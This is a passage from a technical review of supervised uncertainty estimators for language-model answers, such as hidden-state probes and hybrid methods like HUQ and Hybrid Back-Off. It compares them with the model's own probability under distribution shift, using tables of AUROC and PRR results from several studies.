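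Srey and colleagues conclude that structured features are more robust under transfer, but this is much truer of Internal Variance than of structured features in general. SATMD's distances and the ten highest probabilities are also compact summaries, and both transfer worse to a new format than the averaged hidden states do.

The covariance determinant, one of the three numbers in Internal Variance, appears to work better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data only because it is the probe's sole input. With one input, a linear probe can learn little more than whether high values are a good or a bad sign, and if it gets this backwards, an AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.30. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The ranking of the features also changed substantially with Gemma-3-12B, so Internal Variance is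 promising but unproven. The researchers averaged their "MSP" over tokens and fitted it to labels, so the comparison with the usual label-free MSP remains open.

### Adding probabilities to the hidden states

Ha and Vo kept the hidden states and added a few "data-agnostic" features, which should have a similar meaning on any dataset. For multiple-choice questions, these were the four option probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they were the average and maximum over tokens of the negative log-probability and of the entropy.

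The extra features raised AUROC in 32 of the 36 tested combinations of language model, training data and unfamiliar test dataset. The average gain on short answers was 0.058 with Llama2-7B and 0.040 with Mistral-7B. With Llama2-7B, the AUROC of a probe trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA rose from 0.67 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, the average gain was only 0.006 with Llama2-7B and 0.025 with Mistral-7B.

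All four losses occurred with Llama on multiple-choice questions and involved SWAG, the common-sense dataset. Ha and Vo measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Probability features usually ranked highest, but hidden-state features outranked them in the probe trained on SWAG with Llama. If other features predict correctness better in the training dataset, a probe gives little weight to a feature that would transfer well.

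Ha and Vo tried to prevent this by keeping only the 300 hidden-state features most correlated with correctness. They expected the probability features to add most to this reduced set, less to one full layer and least to five layers. The gains followed that order in 7 of 9 transfer tests for three of the four combinations of model and answer format, but in only 3 of 9 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better probe, since the reduced set may start from a lower score. The experiments didn't test a probe that uses only the probability features, so they can't show whether the hidden states contribute anything on unfamiliar data.

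### More labels

Stacey and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the training set for SAPLMA with Llama. Each cell gives PRR for in-distribution, leave-one-out and different-task training, in that order.

| Training answers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.59 / 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.17 / −0.10 |
| 3,600 | 0.59 / 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| 7,200 | 0.62 / 0.40 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.22 / 0.09 |

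The gains are small and uneven. The middle layer's drop to 0.17 is probably due to chance, since 0.17 is only one standard deviation below this probe's five-seed average with 1,800 answers. Even with 7,200 answers, no result under shift reaches MSP's 0.42 for Llama on these datasets. Srey and colleagues saw only modest gains on familiar data beyond 128 to 256 labels, and Nguyen's question classifiers did not improve steadily.

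More labels can help a great deal on familiar data when the data offers few shortcuts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs of true and false statements that share every word except the answer. They trained probes on up to a million examples and found that the error, defined as 1 − AUROC, followed a simple formula. For Qwen2.5 models with N billion parameters and D labels:

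E(N, D) = E(N) + [0.5 − E(N)] × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

Here E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22) is the lowest error that the probe can reach, and 0.5 is the error from guessing. At 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.73 with 1,800 labels, 0.84 with 7,200 and 0.90 with a million. With enough labels, a probe that used every layer and token outperformed a linear probe on one token, but it needed more labels to approach its own best performance. These tests used statements held out from the training dataset, so the formula predicts a probe's performance on that dataset, not how well it transfers to others.

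### More varied training data

Training probes on more varied data has a better record of improving accuracy than training them on more data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on up to 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks. With Llama-2-7B-chat, a logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples and 54% accurate on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on the eight test datasets to 69%. On the same eight datasets, a simpler probe, whose weights are the difference between the average representations of correct and incorrect examples, improved from 51% to 70%.

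Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800. This suggests a few hundred labels spread over many tasks are more useful than thousands from one task. Ha and Vo gained little from training on two datasets instead of one, but two may be too few.

The benefit of a flexible estimator also depends on how varied its training data is. Liu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model to judge answers. The fine-tuned model did worse than the probes after training on one task but clearly better after training on many, with 78% accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks. ProbeDrift found that extra capacity doesn't help, but its training mixtures contained at most nine datasets.

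This is still weak evidence that a probe trained on varied data can replace MSP. Most of the wrong answers came from multiple-choice options or another language model, not the model being tested. The probes beat a probability baseline, which reached 61% accuracy, but the researchers had tuned the baseline's threshold on other tasks. This can lower its accuracy even if it ranks the answers well.

### Larger language models

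No model in ProbeDrift has more than 9 billion parameters, so its ablations leave open whether probes transfer better in larger models. Size clearly helps on familiar data. In Wu and Wei's experiments, error with a million labels was 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the largest needed about 240.

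There is less evidence on transfer. Across tasks, the better of the two probes tested by Liu, Chen and colleagues was 70% accurate with Llama-2-7B-chat, 74% with the 13B version and 77% with Mistral-7B, so size was not the main factor. Asking the model whether an answer was correct, which requires no labels, was 65% accurate with the smaller Llama model and 73% with the larger one. The probe's lead over this method therefore shrank from almost six percentage points to about one.

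## Combining a learned score with the model's own probability

No choice of layer, tokens, architecture or training set made a probe match MSP on unfamiliar short answers. However, a system could combine the two scores, relying on the learned score where labels help and on MSP everywhere else. Whether this works depends mostly on how much weight the learned score keeps where it fails.

### MSP as one more input to the regression

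SATRMD summarises an answer's Mahalanobis distances in ten numbers, c_1 to c_10, and fits a linear regression to them. SATRMD+MSP adds MSP as an eleventh input:

uncertainty = b + w_1 c_1 + … + w_10 c_10 + v × MSP

The labelled answers determine all the weights, including v. If MSP is informative in the training data, v should be negative, so that a more probable answer gets a lower uncertainty score.

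Combining a learned score with the model's own probability works well on familiar data. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, SATRMD+MSP beats MSP in 12 of 16 results with Llama and 11 of 16 with Gemma. On MMLU with Llama, it has a PRR of 0.82, compared with 0.50 for SATRMD alone and 0.41 for MSP alone, so the two scores must detect different errors. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, SATRMD+MSP beats MSP by a wide margin even with fewer than 200 training answers.

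But a fitted mixture can fall below both of its parts, even on familiar data. On SciQ with Llama, SATMD has a PRR of 0.39 and MSP has 0.58, but SATMD+MSP has only 0.18. On MMLU with Gemma, the mixture scores 0.32, while its parts score 0.66 and 0.78. One possible cause is that the procedure recomputes the clouds of good answers after fitting the regression, so the distances change but the regression weights stay the same. The developers did not investigate these cases.

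Unfamiliar data adds two more ways for the weights to go wrong. The first is a change in the size of the other inputs. Suppose the regression has a single distance D and learns

uncertainty = 0.1 × D − 0.5 × MSP

On familiar answers, D ranges from 1 to 4, so the distance term varies by 0.3, while the MSP term varies by up to 0.5. On new answers, D ranges from 10 to 30, so the distance term varies by 2 and MSP can seldom change the ranking. For example, a correct answer with D = 25 and an MSP of 0.9 gets an uncertainty of 2.05, while a wrong answer with D = 15 and an MSP of 0.1 gets 1.45. MSP alone would have ranked these two answers correctly.

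The second problem is that v reflects how useful MSP was in the training data. When ProbeDrift tests on short answers after training on a different task, all the training answers are summaries. MSP ranks summaries at about chance level, and nearly all of them have an MSP close to zero. A regression fitted to these data has little basis for choosing v and could give it the wrong sign.

The results under shift are correspondingly poor, and SATRMD+MSP does worse than MSP alone even though MSP is one of its inputs. On short answers with Llama, Stacey and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.30 for SATRMD+MSP with leave-one-out training and between 0.05 and 0.21 for the larger shifts, compared with 0.57 for MSP. With Gemma, SATRMD+MSP ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 over all four shifts, compared with 0.64 for MSP.

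### HUQ: switching by the learned score

Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) uses a rule with three cases instead of one set of weights. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues developed HUQ to combine epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model hasn't learned, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the task. Their paper, *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023), applies it to tasks such as detecting toxic comments.

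The version for generated text combines U_1 = 1 − MSP with U_2, the SATMD or SATRMD score. It uses a held-out part of the labelled training data to set two thresholds, δ_min and δ_max, and a mixing weight, α. It then applies the following rule to each new answer.

- If U_2 is at most δ_min, the answer counts as familiar. Its score is the rank of U_1 among the familiar answers in the set-aside data.
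- If U_2 is at most δ_min but U_1 is above δ_max, the answer counts as familiar but ambiguous. Its score is the rank of U_1 among all the set-aside answers.
- If U_2 is above δ_min, the score is (1 − α) × the rank of U_2 + α × the rank of U_1, with both ranks taken among all the set-aside answers.

Suppose there are 1,000 set-aside answers, of which 600 are familiar, and α is 0.5. A familiar answer with a higher U_1 than 300 of the 600 familiar answers scores 300. An ambiguous answer with a higher U_1 than 900 of all 1,000 answers scores 900. An unfamiliar answer that ranks 800th by the learned score and 400th by MSP scores 600.

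HUQ thus uses MSP alone for answers that look familiar and mixes in the learned score for those that don't. This suits a learned score that detects unfamiliar inputs, but it is an odd choice for one that becomes unreliable on them. HUQ also has no independent check on familiarity. It uses U_2, the output of a regression trained to predict answer quality, both to decide which case applies and as part of the mixture.

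On familiar data, HUQ-SATRMD beat MSP in 13 of 16 results with Llama and tied in one. To detect false claims in long answers by Mistral 7B Instruct, the developers replaced MSP with claim-conditioned probability. Adding SATRMD to this probability raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.75.

The next table gives the developers' leave-one-out results with Llama, as PRR.

| Test dataset and mark | MSP | SATRMD+MSP | HUQ-SATRMD |
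|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.207 | 0.413 |
| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

On SamSum, SATRMD+MSP has less than half of MSP's PRR when the summaries are scored with ROUGE-L, but it beats MSP when the same summaries are scored with AlignScore. Its regression was trained to predict AlignScore, so part of the loss under ROUGE-L may come from the change of metric rather than the change of dataset. A change of metric does not explain the loss on TruthfulQA.

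HUQ-SATRMD avoids these losses and has the best average rank of the methods tested. But it is within 0.04 of MSP in five of the seven rows, so its advantage over MSP comes mainly from SciQ and MMLU. Puzzlingly, it does better on MMLU without any MMLU training answers (0.770) than with them (0.609). This result comes from one dataset and one language model, so it is weak evidence for the broad generalisation that the developers infer from it.

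ProbeDrift's larger shifts contradict it. The table gives PRR on short answers with Llama, including the learned scores on their own.

| Score | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATMD alone | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SATRMD alone | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
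| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| MSP alone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With leave-one-out training, both versions of HUQ perform far better than their learned scores alone, and HUQ-SATMD slightly outperforms MSP. Under the larger shifts, adding MSP makes little difference, and HUQ stays within 0.10 of the learned score alone. The pattern is the same for Gemma, with differences of at most 0.12.

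The ranking step is a likely explanation, though neither study tested it. In the last three columns, all the training answers are long. A 30-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has an MSP of about 0.001. Short answers with MSPs of 0.9 and 0.2 are both more probable than almost every such summary, so both receive the lowest possible rank for U_1. MSP itself would have separated them easily, but their ranks tie, so only the learned score can order them. The leave-one-out mixtures contain other datasets with short answers, so short answers with different MSPs still receive different ranks for U_1.

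### Hybrid Back-Off: less weight on the probe farther out

Stacey and colleagues designed Hybrid Back-Off to shift weight in the opposite direction, away from the learned score as answers become less familiar. It combines MSP with the middle-layer SAPLMA probe and measures familiarity separately, by Mahalanobis distance.

The method places the new answer's distance among those of the N training answers. If it ranks r-th from the closest, then R = r / (N + 1), which runs from near 0 for the most typical answers to 1 for an answer farther out than all the training data. The weights are

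weight of MSP = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

weight of probe = 1 − weight of MSP

and the final score is

uncertainty = weight of probe × probe's rank + weight of MSP × MSP's rank

Both scores rank the answer against the rest of the test set, from 0 (most certain) to 1. For an answer with R = 0.2, the weights are 0.7 for MSP and 0.3 for the probe. If its uncertainty rank is 0.2 under MSP and 0.9 under the probe, the result is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. With R = 0.6, the probe's weight would be 0 and the result would be 0.2.

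The probe therefore never has more than half the weight. If new answers were spread over the same distances as the training answers, half of them would be scored by MSP alone, and the probe's average weight would be 12.5%. Even at this small weight, adding the probe improves on MSP on familiar data, as the short-answer results show.

| Score (PRR, Llama / Gemma) | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Each larger shift |
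|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| MSP | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

Under the larger shifts, Hybrid Back-Off scores the same as MSP because it falls back to MSP entirely. This is much safer than the other mixtures, but the operator gains nothing from the labels they paid for. In the leave-one-out test, the method gains 0.04 over MSP with Llama and loses 0.03 with Gemma, so on average the two are about level. Hybrid Back-Off has a clear benefit on familiar data, and its fallback to MSP protects against the probe's failure elsewhere.

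Stacey and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which MSP's weight is R itself, so that the probe dominates for the most typical answers. With Llama, its leave-one-out PRR was 0.55, slightly below MSP. Under the larger shifts it matched MSP at 0.57, which suggests that nearly all the new answers lay farther out than nearly all the training answers. A change of task seems easy to detect from distance. Distance is less helpful in the leave-one-out case, where the probe can be wrong about a new answer that lies close to the training data.

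The choice between the two versions used SciQ, one of the three test sets. Without SciQ, the leave-one-out PRR with Llama is 0.59 for Hybrid Back-Off and 0.57 for MSP, so the gain shrinks to 0.02.

Falling back on MSP makes sense only where MSP works. On familiar long answers, the probe alone has a PRR of 0.32 with both Llama and Gemma, while Hybrid Back-Off has 0.20 with Llama and 0.03 with Gemma. On long answers under the larger shifts, Hybrid Back-Off again does no better than chance. Its developers introduced it for short answers and leave long ones to future work.

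The ranks are also hard to use in a deployed system, which usually has to decide on each answer as it arrives. R depends only on the training data, but the other two ranks require all the test answers at once. An operator could rank new answers against earlier ones, but the earlier questions would have to resemble the current ones, or the ranks could bunch together as they probably do in HUQ.

### Averaging with equal weights

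Combining scores without fitted weights avoids the risk of learning bad weights, but it can still hurt performance. Nguyen averaged several scores that need no correctness labels and compared this combined score with average log-probability alone. The scores included log-probability, the model's answer when asked whether it is confident, the agreement between two generated answers, and the similarity of the question to stored questions.

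| Score (AUROC on MMLU-Pro) | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability alone | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 |
| Average with stated confidence | 0.634 | 0.645 | 0.669 |
| Average of all signals | 0.523 | 0.643 | 0.643 |

The average is worse in every case, and with Qwen the full average is close to guessing. Nguyen attributes this to equal weighting, which lets weaker signals weaken a strong one. That fits the pattern across models, since stated confidence has an AUROC of only 0.562 with Qwen but 0.614 with Llama, where it is much closer to log-probability. Similarity to stored questions ranks answers worse than chance on its own, so including it was bound to make a simple average worse.

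Even with equal weights, a score that varies from 0.1 to 0.9 affects an average far more than one that varies from 0.5 to 0.6. Nguyen mapped log-probability to the range from 0 to 1 with a function whose constants don't affect log-probability's own AUROC but do help determine how much it influences an average. The experiment contains no trained probe, so it illustrates a general risk of mixing scores rather than a drawback of using labels.

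### A regression on entropy and a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues used labeled data to fit a logistic regression that combines only two inputs into one score. One is a risk score based on entropy or average log-probability, and the other is the risk estimated by their correctness probe. They hoped the probe would catch the confident errors that entropy misses, and the two inputs were only moderately correlated on TriviaQA, at 0.34 to 0.54.

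With Qwen on TriviaQA, combining the probe with sampled semantic entropy gave an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.888 for the probe alone, the better of the two individual scores. With Ministral, the combination scored 0.796, below the 0.823 for entropy alone. Phillips and colleagues describe the improvements in AUROC as consistent. That is fair for average log-probability, since adding the probe raised AUROC in 10 of 12 model-dataset pairs. But adding the probe to sampled entropy, the strongest of their label-free scores, lowered AUROC in 7 of 12. By the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which gives more weight to confident errors, the same addition helped in 7 of 12.

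Many of these differences are small for test sets of 150 questions. The exception is MedicalQA with Ministral, where entropy has an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569, and the combination only 0.628. A regression that accounted for the probe's weakness would have produced a score close to entropy's.

The way Phillips and colleagues fitted the regression could account for this. They used the same 700 questions to train the probe and to fit the regression, so the regression's weights depend on the probe's predictions for answers it had been trained on. Overfitting to those answers makes the probe look more reliable than it is. They acknowledge a mild bias of this kind and limit it with a strong penalty on large weights. The usual remedy is to fit the regression on answers that weren't used to train the probe. They tested only on new questions from the training dataset, so the experiment doesn't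 show how well the fitted weights work under distribution shift.

### Many scores and a record of past answers

The clearest gains from trained aggregation are on models that don't expose their internal values. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) argues that anyone deploying a model already needs labelled answers to evaluate it, and might as well train on them. Its experiments use three versions of GPT-4.1 and four question-answering datasets.

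The classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest, takes two kinds of input. The first is a set of existing scores that need no labels, namely the confidence the model states when asked and measures of how much 21 sampled answers agree in meaning. The second comes from a store of past questions with graded answers. For each new question, the method finds the 20 most similar past questions and records how similar they are and whether the model answered them correctly.

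The trained combination had a higher AUROC than the best label-free score in 11 of 12 cases and was 0.004 lower in the other. The average gain was about 0.03. On SciQ with GPT-4.1-nano, for example, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.843. Mbacke and colleagues also trained classifiers without sampling, using just stated confidence and the past answers. These beat stated confidence by only about 0.015 on average.

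Mbacke and colleagues did not use MSP as an input or a baseline, and they trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset. They list this dependence on the dataset as a limitation. It affects the inputs drawn from past answers most. When users turn to a new subject, even the 20 nearest past questions may be far from the new one, and the model's record on them may be a poor guide to how it will do.

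## Why studies disagree about generalisation

ProbeDrift reports discouraging results on unfamiliar data, but several groups report trained estimators that clearly outperform label-free scores on new topics, formats and even languages. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study scored, how much its test data differed from its training data, and which baseline it used.

### Scoring names and dates

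In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each entity by searching the web for evidence of it. The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. One version is a linear probe on a hidden state near the last layer. The other also trains a small set of weights added to the language model, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

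The training data were about 25,000 answers from five language models. Most were long answers to factual prompts, and 3,000 were answers to TriviaQA questions. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, in that order. The label-free column shows the best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

| Test data | Best label-free score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
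| LongFact (familiar long answers) | 0.760 / 0.714 | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.894 / 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical answers, not in training) | 0.665 / 0.647 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.896 / 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (familiar short answers) | 0.938 / 0.842 | 0.918 / 0.948 | 0.965 / 0.983 |
| MATH (not in training) | 0.852 / 0.793 | 0.845 / 0.864 | 0.885 / 0.875 |

On the medical answers, the probes lead by 0.19 to 0.26, although none of the training prompts came from that dataset. The linear probe falls behind only with the smaller model, where token entropy beats it on TriviaQA and semantic entropy beats it narrowly on MATH. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues also report good results on long answers. Their probe performed about as well as methods that sample many answers.

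Two features of the comparison may inflate the probes' lead. Obeso and colleagues did not test claim-conditioned probability, which is often the strongest label-free score for parts of a long text. They also used the same procedure to label the training and test data. That procedure marked an entity as invented if Claude found too little information about it, so a probe could score better by learning which real entities are obscure. When the researchers planted errors in accurate passages, the procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

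The probes are also less useful for abstaining than their AUROC suggests. Obeso and colleagues had the larger model stop and decline whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

### Treating a whole answer as one entity

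In tests by Stacey and colleagues, the released probe ranked long answers no better than chance, with a PRR of 0.01 on XSum, −0.01 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.05 on PubMedQA. They scored each answer as a single entity, so the probe's usual rule gives the whole answer the score of the token rated most likely to be wrong.

For long answers, this is not a fair test of a method built for entities. Suppose the probe raises a false alarm on 5% of accurate entities. An accurate summary with two entities has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with ten entities has a 40% chance. The highest score therefore tends to rise with the number of entities, whatever the quality of the summary. AlignScore grades the text as a whole, so one wrong date may barely change the result. *HalluEntity*, which introduces a dataset with a label for each entity, makes the related criticism that scores for whole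 sentences and paragraphs can't show which entity is wrong.

A summary is wrong if it contradicts the article, even if its claims are otherwise true. Obeso and colleagues state that their method doesn't explicitly target such errors.

Scoring a whole text by its highest-scoring token can work. Obeso and colleagues used this method on MATH and got an AUROC of at least 0.845. It should also do little harm on trivia, where the answer is usually a single entity. Yet in ProbeDrift the probe's PRR on TriviaQA was only 0.37, far lower than one would expect from an AUROC of 0.965.

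A mismatch between language models might explain this. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. ProbeDrift lists the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B as separate models but doesn't specify which one it used with these probes. If it used the original, the probes were applied to hidden states from a model they weren't trained on.

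The near-zero results therefore show that the probe ranks whole summaries poorly, but they don't contradict its success at finding invented names. A direct test of generalisation would label the entities in answers from a new task and compare the probe with the model's own probability for the same entities.

### A new topic or a new task

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* also scores parts of an answer, in this case single claims. The training texts for its estimator, Uhead, were biographies written by Mistral 7B Instruct. The test texts were by the same model, but about cities, films, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and events. GPT-4o labelled the claims in both sets.

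The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the claims that a score flags are false and few false claims are missed. Random scores get a value equal to the share of false claims. That share differs by topic, so the last column below averages the results over the seven new topics.

| Score | Biographies | Seven new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.29 | 0.15 |
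| MSP applied to claims | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Factoscope | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Uhead | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Uhead beat claim-conditioned probability on every new topic, by 0.10 to 0.23. In a separate experiment with Gemma 2 9B, a version of Uhead trained on English biographies beat the best label-free score on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German by 0.09 to 0.13.

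The older estimators SAPLMA and Lookback Lens also keep a lead on new topics on average, although both fall well below MSP on unfamiliar short answers in ProbeDrift. Uhead's particular design therefore can't be the main reason for the favourable result, and the size of the shift is a better explanation. When the topic changes from people to cities, the prompt style, approximate answer form and label source stay the same, but when ProbeDrift trains on summaries and tests on trivia, the task, subject and answer length change together.

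Adding training texts about the six topics not being tested improved Uhead by at most 0.02, which also suggests that the seven topics are not very new to the estimator.

The baseline is also much weaker in this study. On landmarks, claim-level MSP scores 0.14, barely better than the 0.12 for random, whereas MSP on ProbeDrift's short answers has a PRR of about 0.6. A trained estimator can therefore lose much of its accuracy and still beat MSP on long texts, but the same loss puts it behind MSP on short answers.

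The kind of shift can also change which inputs look best. Uhead uses attention weights and token probabilities because hidden states led to rapid overfitting. On held-out biographies, it scored 0.64 with these inputs and 0.58 with hidden states. ProbeDrift compared attention and hidden states using the SAPLMA network for both. With leave-one-out training, they performed almost equally, with PRRs of 0.28 for attention and 0.29 for hidden states. After training on a different task, attention dropped to 0.13 and hidden states only to 0.25.

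Obeso and colleagues tested a change of answer length that looks harder. On TriviaQA, linear probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. On long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones. Transfer from long to short answers probably worked better than in ProbeDrift because the probe scored an entity in both cases, whereas a SAPLMA probe that averages over a whole answer has to go from averaging perhaps 50 tokens to averaging two or three.

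### Training the language model as well

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used far more varied training data. They collected about 20,000 labelled answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, in both its multiple-choice form and a version where the model writes its own answer. Their six models were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each.

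One study compared a small network on the model's last-layer hidden states with two LoRA estimators that adjust the model's internal features. The better LoRA estimator is given a question and a proposed answer and is trained to label the answer correct or incorrect. It beat the label-free scores on both versions of MMLU. On the open-ended version, even the weakest model with this training separated right from wrong answers much better than the strongest model without it did when prompted for its confidence. About 1,000 labels were enough to beat the simpler methods, and the gains slowed after about 5,000.

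The estimator also generalised across some changes in the data. It did about as well on social science questions as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science. It transferred from multiple-choice questions to written answers, where it did better than a small network trained on written answers.

Kapoor and colleagues' small network, which leaves the language model unchanged, did not transfer well from multiple-choice questions to written answers. This agrees with ProbeDrift, which tested only estimators that leave the model unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues' success with LoRA therefore doesn't contradict ProbeDrift's main results. It suggests that training more of the model on varied data may work where a small probe does not, as Liu, Chen and colleagues also found when they fine-tuned a whole model on many tasks.

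It is still unclear whether this estimator beats MSP under a shift. Kapoor and colleagues used perplexity as the probability baseline for written answers, and in the format test they compared the estimator with an untrained model's judgement of whether the answer was true.

To examine what the estimator had learned, the study replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. This estimator did about as well as the small network and much worse than the original LoRA estimator. Question difficulty therefore explains part of the performance, but the full estimator also learned to judge the answer. In another test, a Mistral estimator predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2's own estimator did. An estimator like this works partly as a second model checking the first, so it may use information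 that the answering model's probabilities don't contain.

### Mixing easy and hard cases

Xie, Lesperance and Taylor (2026), in *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning*, report a large gain from training on labels when the test images came from the same dataset. GPT-4o identifies rare insects and other arthropods from descriptions of photographs. It names the class, order, family, genus and species in turn, and stops when it is unsure. Because GPT-4o's hidden states are not public, they trained small networks on features from an open model that reads the same text. The data came from 829 images, and the test images were not used in training.

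The baseline was the average log-probability of GPT-4o's output. With Qwen3 as the open model, AUROC depends heavily on how the results are combined:

| Score | All ranks pooled | Average of the five ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.573 | 0.621 |
| Network with one output | 0.743 | 0.520 |
| Network with an output for each rank | 0.749 | 0.491 |

The trained networks are far ahead when answers from all taxonomic ranks are pooled, but close to guessing within a rank. GPT-4o gets 97% of classes right, 87% of orders, 69% of families and about 45% of genera and species. A score based only on the accuracy at each rank would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.78, similar to that of the trained networks. This estimate uses the paper's counts of answers before invalid samples were removed.

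Xie and colleagues note that the easy ranks dominate the pooled figure, and argue that pooling suits a system with a single threshold. This is reasonable, since rejecting species names before class names does avoid errors, but a simple rule to distrust the finer ranks might avoid about as many. The experiment doesn't show that the networks can distinguish correct species names from incorrect ones, which would be hard to establish with only 55 species-level answers before filtering.

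### Missing baselines in earlier papers

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers from 2024 onwards on trained estimators, 13 of which included a test on unfamiliar data. By their count, 54% tested only one kind of shift, 46% lacked a strong label-free baseline such as MSP or perplexity, and 61% lacked a strong supervised baseline, meaning a simple probe on a hidden state from a layer between the first and last. No two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar test datasets.

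Seven of the 13 papers in their table present a method that, on average, beat all its baselines on unfamiliar data, but none of the seven includes both kinds of strong baseline. Some of these methods might not win against a complete set of baselines.

Without a simple probe for comparison, a paper can't show that its new design is better than an older one, but it can still show that labels helped if it includes label-free scores. This applies to Obeso and colleagues' study and to the Uhead paper. A paper that compares its method only with other supervised methods can't show that labels were worth collecting. Kamath and colleagues' early success with a calibrator is easier to interpret because they compared it directly with the maximum softmax probability.

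### When the marks favour the baseline

Evaluation can also be unfair to the trained estimator when MSP and the correctness function are both biased against long answers. Suppose an answer to a question about a capital city is marked correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5, and the reference is "Tokyo". A six-word answer that includes "Tokyo" has only one matching word, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is marked incorrect.

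| Answer | In fact | Marked | MSP | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (for France) | Right | Right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lima (for Ecuador) | Wrong | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | Right | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 |

MSP puts two of the four correct-wrong pairs in the right order when the answers are labelled by the facts, so its AUROC is 0.5. The probe orders all four pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 1. However, only the Paris answer is marked correct, and both scores rank it above two of the other three answers, so both have an AUROC of 0.67 when scored against the marks. The faulty mark therefore raises MSP above chance and removes the probe's measured advantage.

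Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice when they tested eight uncertainty scores with seven correctness functions on one-sentence answers. Ranking answers by length alone was competitive with the uncertainty scores when the correctness function measured word overlap or embedding similarity, but length ranked last when a language model judged the answers. They suggest that the same bias may have inflated MSP's ranking in a 2023 paper on LM-Polygraph, a widely used software package for comparing uncertainty scores.

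Length bias probably doesn't explain most of MSP's lead in ProbeDrift. The short answers there average about two words, and Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore, which ProbeDrift mainly uses, did not depend on length. But with Llama, MSP's lead over the middle-layer SAPLMA probe with leave-one-out training grows as the marking rule becomes stricter about wording, from 0.11 under AlignScore to 0.21 under exact match.

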